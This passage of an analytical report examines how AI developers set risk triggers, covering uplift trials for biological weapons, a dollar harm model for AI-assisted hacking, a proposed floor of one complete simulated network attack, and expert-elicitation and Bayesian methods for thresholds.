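According to Anthropic's threat analysis, risk would stay acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 in a "real-world" trial. The whole interval for the pooled estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, is below that trigger. But the estimate is for a single task, and making a weapon requires many. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of five independent tasks, it would make success on all five almost 6 times as likely, which is above the uplift of 5 that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. The advantage did not appear to grow this way in the trial. The estimate for the three-task core sequence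 was 1.32, though this is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial's scope also limits the comparison, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the tasks separately instead of as one project. They also used models from mid-2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was scoring 0.59 on the virology test. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes with DNA that held participants back. Few people got past that task, so better advice on it could raise the completion rate considerably. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

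Even in this trial, the researchers had to set passing scores. After it ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they reduced the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure because of constraints in the experiment. The timing protected the comparison between the groups, but the change could affect how many people in either group counted as successful. If a developer decided that a model was too dangerous once 10% of novices could complete the sequence with its help, that limit would be stricter or more lenient depending on how the researchers defined success.

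### Anthropic's trigger of 2

Anthropic has also measured uplift among experts by asking people with PhD-level training to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had a model without safeguards, and others had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring rubric, which counts up to 18 critical failures. Uplift is again a ratio of average scores. Before the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic decided that an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal of increasing capability.

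| Model | Average score with the model | Average critical failures | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 9.57 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 8.36 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 5.8 | 1.97 |

Opus 4.5's uplift of 1.97 was just below the trigger of 2. That uplift implies that the internet group averaged about 34%, so one more percentage point in the model group's average would have brought the result to 2. Anterola and colleagues describe the uplift figures as small-sample estimates without confidence intervals, and the text of Anthropic's report gives no group sizes. If each group had ten people, about as many as in Anthropic's earlier trial on acquiring a weapon, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.7, and a result just below 2 would be little different from one just above it.

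The uplift also depends on how much time people have. Both groups had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the internet group's average rose from about 27% to about 34%. Anthropic was right to compare each model group with people who had the same amount of time. But if experts with only the internet had enough time to average more than 50%, no model could reach an uplift of 2. Whoever sets the trigger therefore needs to justify the time limit as well as the uplift threshold.

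Anthropic calls its triggers "highly conservative". One critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and success on paper may not carry over to the laboratory. These are good reasons to think a model just above the triggers could still be far from dangerous. But they apply equally well to an uplift of 1.5 or 3, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 2.

If a single critical failure ruins a protocol, the share of protocols with none is a better measure than the average number of failures. Suppose the 18 possible failures are independent and equally likely. With an average of 4.5 failures, only about 1 protocol in 180 would have none, and the average would have to fall to about 0.7 before half the protocols had none. On this assumption, an average of 4.5 is a very early warning. In practice, failures probably cluster, so a few skilled people might write sound protocols even if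 the average was high. Anthropic could check this by counting the protocols with no critical failures, and it could publish the number.

In April 2026, experts working with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card. This is below 4.5, but the two figures are comparable only if the rubric stayed the same. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for new biological weapons. That judgment is consistent with treating 4.5 as a signal rather than a limit, but it doesn't show what number would have changed the decision.

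Anterola and colleagues consider these expert trials the most relevant of the biology evaluations they reviewed, because people use the model to plan a whole project. They also note that other researchers can't repeat the trials. Such a trial is a better test than multiple-choice questions, but its trigger score needs separate evidence.

A trigger's meaning can also change unnoticed when it is carried from one kind of trial to another. The 1.97 from the expert trial compares average marks on a written plan, while the 1.42 from the novice trial compares success rates in a laboratory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI companies and researchers define uplift in conflicting ways, and that OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model. A rule that restricts any model with an uplift above 2 is therefore ambiguous unless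 it specifies how uplift is measured.

### A harm model for hacking

To estimate how much harm a model could add through hacking, Anterola and colleagues multiply three numbers for each type of attack:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. One of the ten types of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The researchers assume that there would be 50,000 attempts a year without AI and that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000. If 60% of the additional attempts succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion.

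The 60% comes from a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues use this score directly as the success rate against real companies. They also estimated the rate by multiplying probabilities for each phase of an attack, which gave 8.4%. With that figure, the added harm from ransomware against large companies would be $1.7 billion instead of $12 billion. They don't resolve the difference between the two estimates, although a trigger score depends directly on how test results relate to real-world success.

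Most of the other inputs are also the researchers' own assumptions. They split an estimated $500 billion of annual cybercrime damage among the ten types so that the parts would add up, without independent data for each type. They acknowledge this and write that nobody should use the figures for release decisions without independent validation. They also leave out the ways AI can help defenders.

Anterola and colleagues' main conclusion is that the total damage from public access to a model like Mythos Preview would exceed $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. This conclusion is more reliable than its inputs, because the total would have to be almost 70 times too high for it to be wrong. The comparison with the law is less exact. The law refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the modelled total comes from many small crimes such as phishing, where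 criminals trick people into revealing passwords.

The risk model also shows why one trigger score may not suit every kind of release. The estimated harm would fall from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion if only vetted customers could use the AI model, and would double if anyone could download it. These adjustments are assumptions too, but developers could measure some of what they depend on, such as how often an attacker gets through the vetting. To bring the estimate below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access.

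### A trigger of one complete attack

Anterola and colleagues propose that developers strengthen safeguards once a model completes the 32-step attack even once, within a computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. They call this a floor, meaning a minimum rule that every company would share. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, so it would need stronger safeguards under this rule, as would Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 would not, because it completed the attack in none of its 10 attempts.

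The harm model doesn't support this cut. Its estimate of added harm is $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the attack, mostly from phishing and other simple crimes, and $55.9 billion for one that completes it 2 times in 10. Modelled harm is therefore about 50 times the $1 billion reference before a model reaches the floor, and only 12% higher at 2 out of 10. If the harm figures determined the trigger, it would have to be much lower, probably on a different test.

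The researchers write that the floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They argue that the first complete attack marks a real change in what models can do, since no model before 2026 had managed one, and that zero is harder to dispute than a figure like 5%. The argument has some force because outsiders could check the result, and two companies with different views of risk could agree on it. But a new ability isn't necessarily an unacceptable danger, and the argument doesn't show that safeguards were adequate before the first completion.

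How strict a cut at zero is also depends partly on the number of attempts. To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is always enough, so the requirement doesn't protect against a lucky run. One success in 10 attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would therefore exceed the cut in 40% of tests with 10 attempts and 92% of tests with 50.

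Ten attempts are also too few to distinguish some of these models. A model with a true completion rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, so Opus 4.6 could be as capable as GPT-5.5 on this test. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts in the Institute's earlier evaluation, rather than 6. Both results are above the floor, but they would give very different figures for attacks on large companies if used as success rates in the harm model.

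### Why there is no floor for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't yet set a floor. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. If a novice has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of getting through everything else, perfect help with planning would raise the overall chance from 0.5% to 1%. That is an uplift of 2, but 99% of attempts would still fail. Whether the extra half percentage point is acceptable depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does.

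Researchers can't observe any of those numbers. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data for estimating attempts, success or harm. Wrong estimates about hacking, by contrast, can be corrected using data on real attacks. Anterola and colleagues also found no biology evaluation that covers every stage, is independently validated and is still hard enough to distinguish the best models. They caution that AI design tools and laboratory automation may already be weakening the physical barriers that make most attempts fail.

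They do outline a possible floor. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates many times to show the range of uncertainty. The floor would apply if uplift at the 90th percentile was above a limit such as 2. The gains would have to come from the most difficult stages, because help with easy stages changes little.

The 2 comes from Anthropic's expert trial, where it was a ratio of average marks on a written protocol. In the proposed floor, it would be a ratio of the chances of completing a whole attack. These ratios can be very different. A ratio of 2.5 between partial scores corresponded to a ratio of 100 between success rates in the earlier five-step example. A justification for the original 2 therefore wouldn't by itself justify using 2 in the floor, and Anthropic hadn't published one. Anterola and colleagues offer 2 only as an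 example, and describe the floor as a specification for later work.

The choice of the 90th percentile also needs a reason. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate shows how much the choice matters, even though their trial covered laboratory tasks rather than all the stages of an attack. If the uncertainty around 1.42 follows a log-normal curve, there is about a 13% chance that the true effect is above 2, and the 90th percentile is about 2.1. A rule based on the 90th percentile, unlike one based on the best estimate, would require stronger safeguards for the models of mid-2025, although slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it. The 90th percentile is reasonable if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. It also gives developers a reason to run larger trials, since a narrower interval could bring a harmless model below the limit.

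### Estimates from experts and Bayesian networks

Where nobody can observe the outcomes, developers have to rely on expert judgement. Anterola and colleagues build on a 2025 method by Murray, Barrett and others that converts benchmark scores into estimates of risk. The method uses a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see what the rest of the panel thinks and revise their own. Language models playing the part of experts supply further estimates, and a simulation combines all the estimates into a range of possible harm.

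The procedure resembles an Angoff panel, with a hypothetical attacker in place of the borderline candidate. It has the same weakness, because experts may not share a clear picture of someone they have never observed. But it produces an estimate of how the attacker's success changes with test results, which is necessary for setting a trigger score, and that estimate includes the experts' disagreement.

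So far, human experts have checked only a small part of this work. Barrett and colleagues' study of hacking covers nine scenarios, but its human panel considered only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Anterola and colleagues reached their figure of 8.4% by applying that scenario's phase-by-phase probabilities to attacks that take over a company's network. They acknowledge that the two kinds of attack are difficult at different points. When they varied the probabilities for the two phases that matter most in a network takeover, the chance of success ranged from about 5% to 12%.

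*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining benchmark scores, expert testing and reports of real attacks in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as a model's skill at writing convincing messages and the share of phishing attacks that succeed, with probabilities that describe how each affects the others. The developer recalculates the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

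In a simple version, a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would greatly increase successful phishing. It then runs a test that 80% of such models and 30% of other models would pass. If the model passes, the probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. If the developer had started from 5%, passing would have raised it to only about 12%. Because the assumptions are explicit, a critic can dispute the 30% or the initial 20% instead of the whole verdict.

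Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, and one of the company policies they review, from the AI company Magic, already has a quantitative threshold. A model reaches it by reducing an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. With a network, a developer could estimate how likely a model is to reach that threshold and how much damage would follow. The developer could then explain why the threshold should be ten rather than five, provided that someone had first decided how much damage was too much. Jackson and colleagues apply their approach to phishing but don't propose any thresholds.
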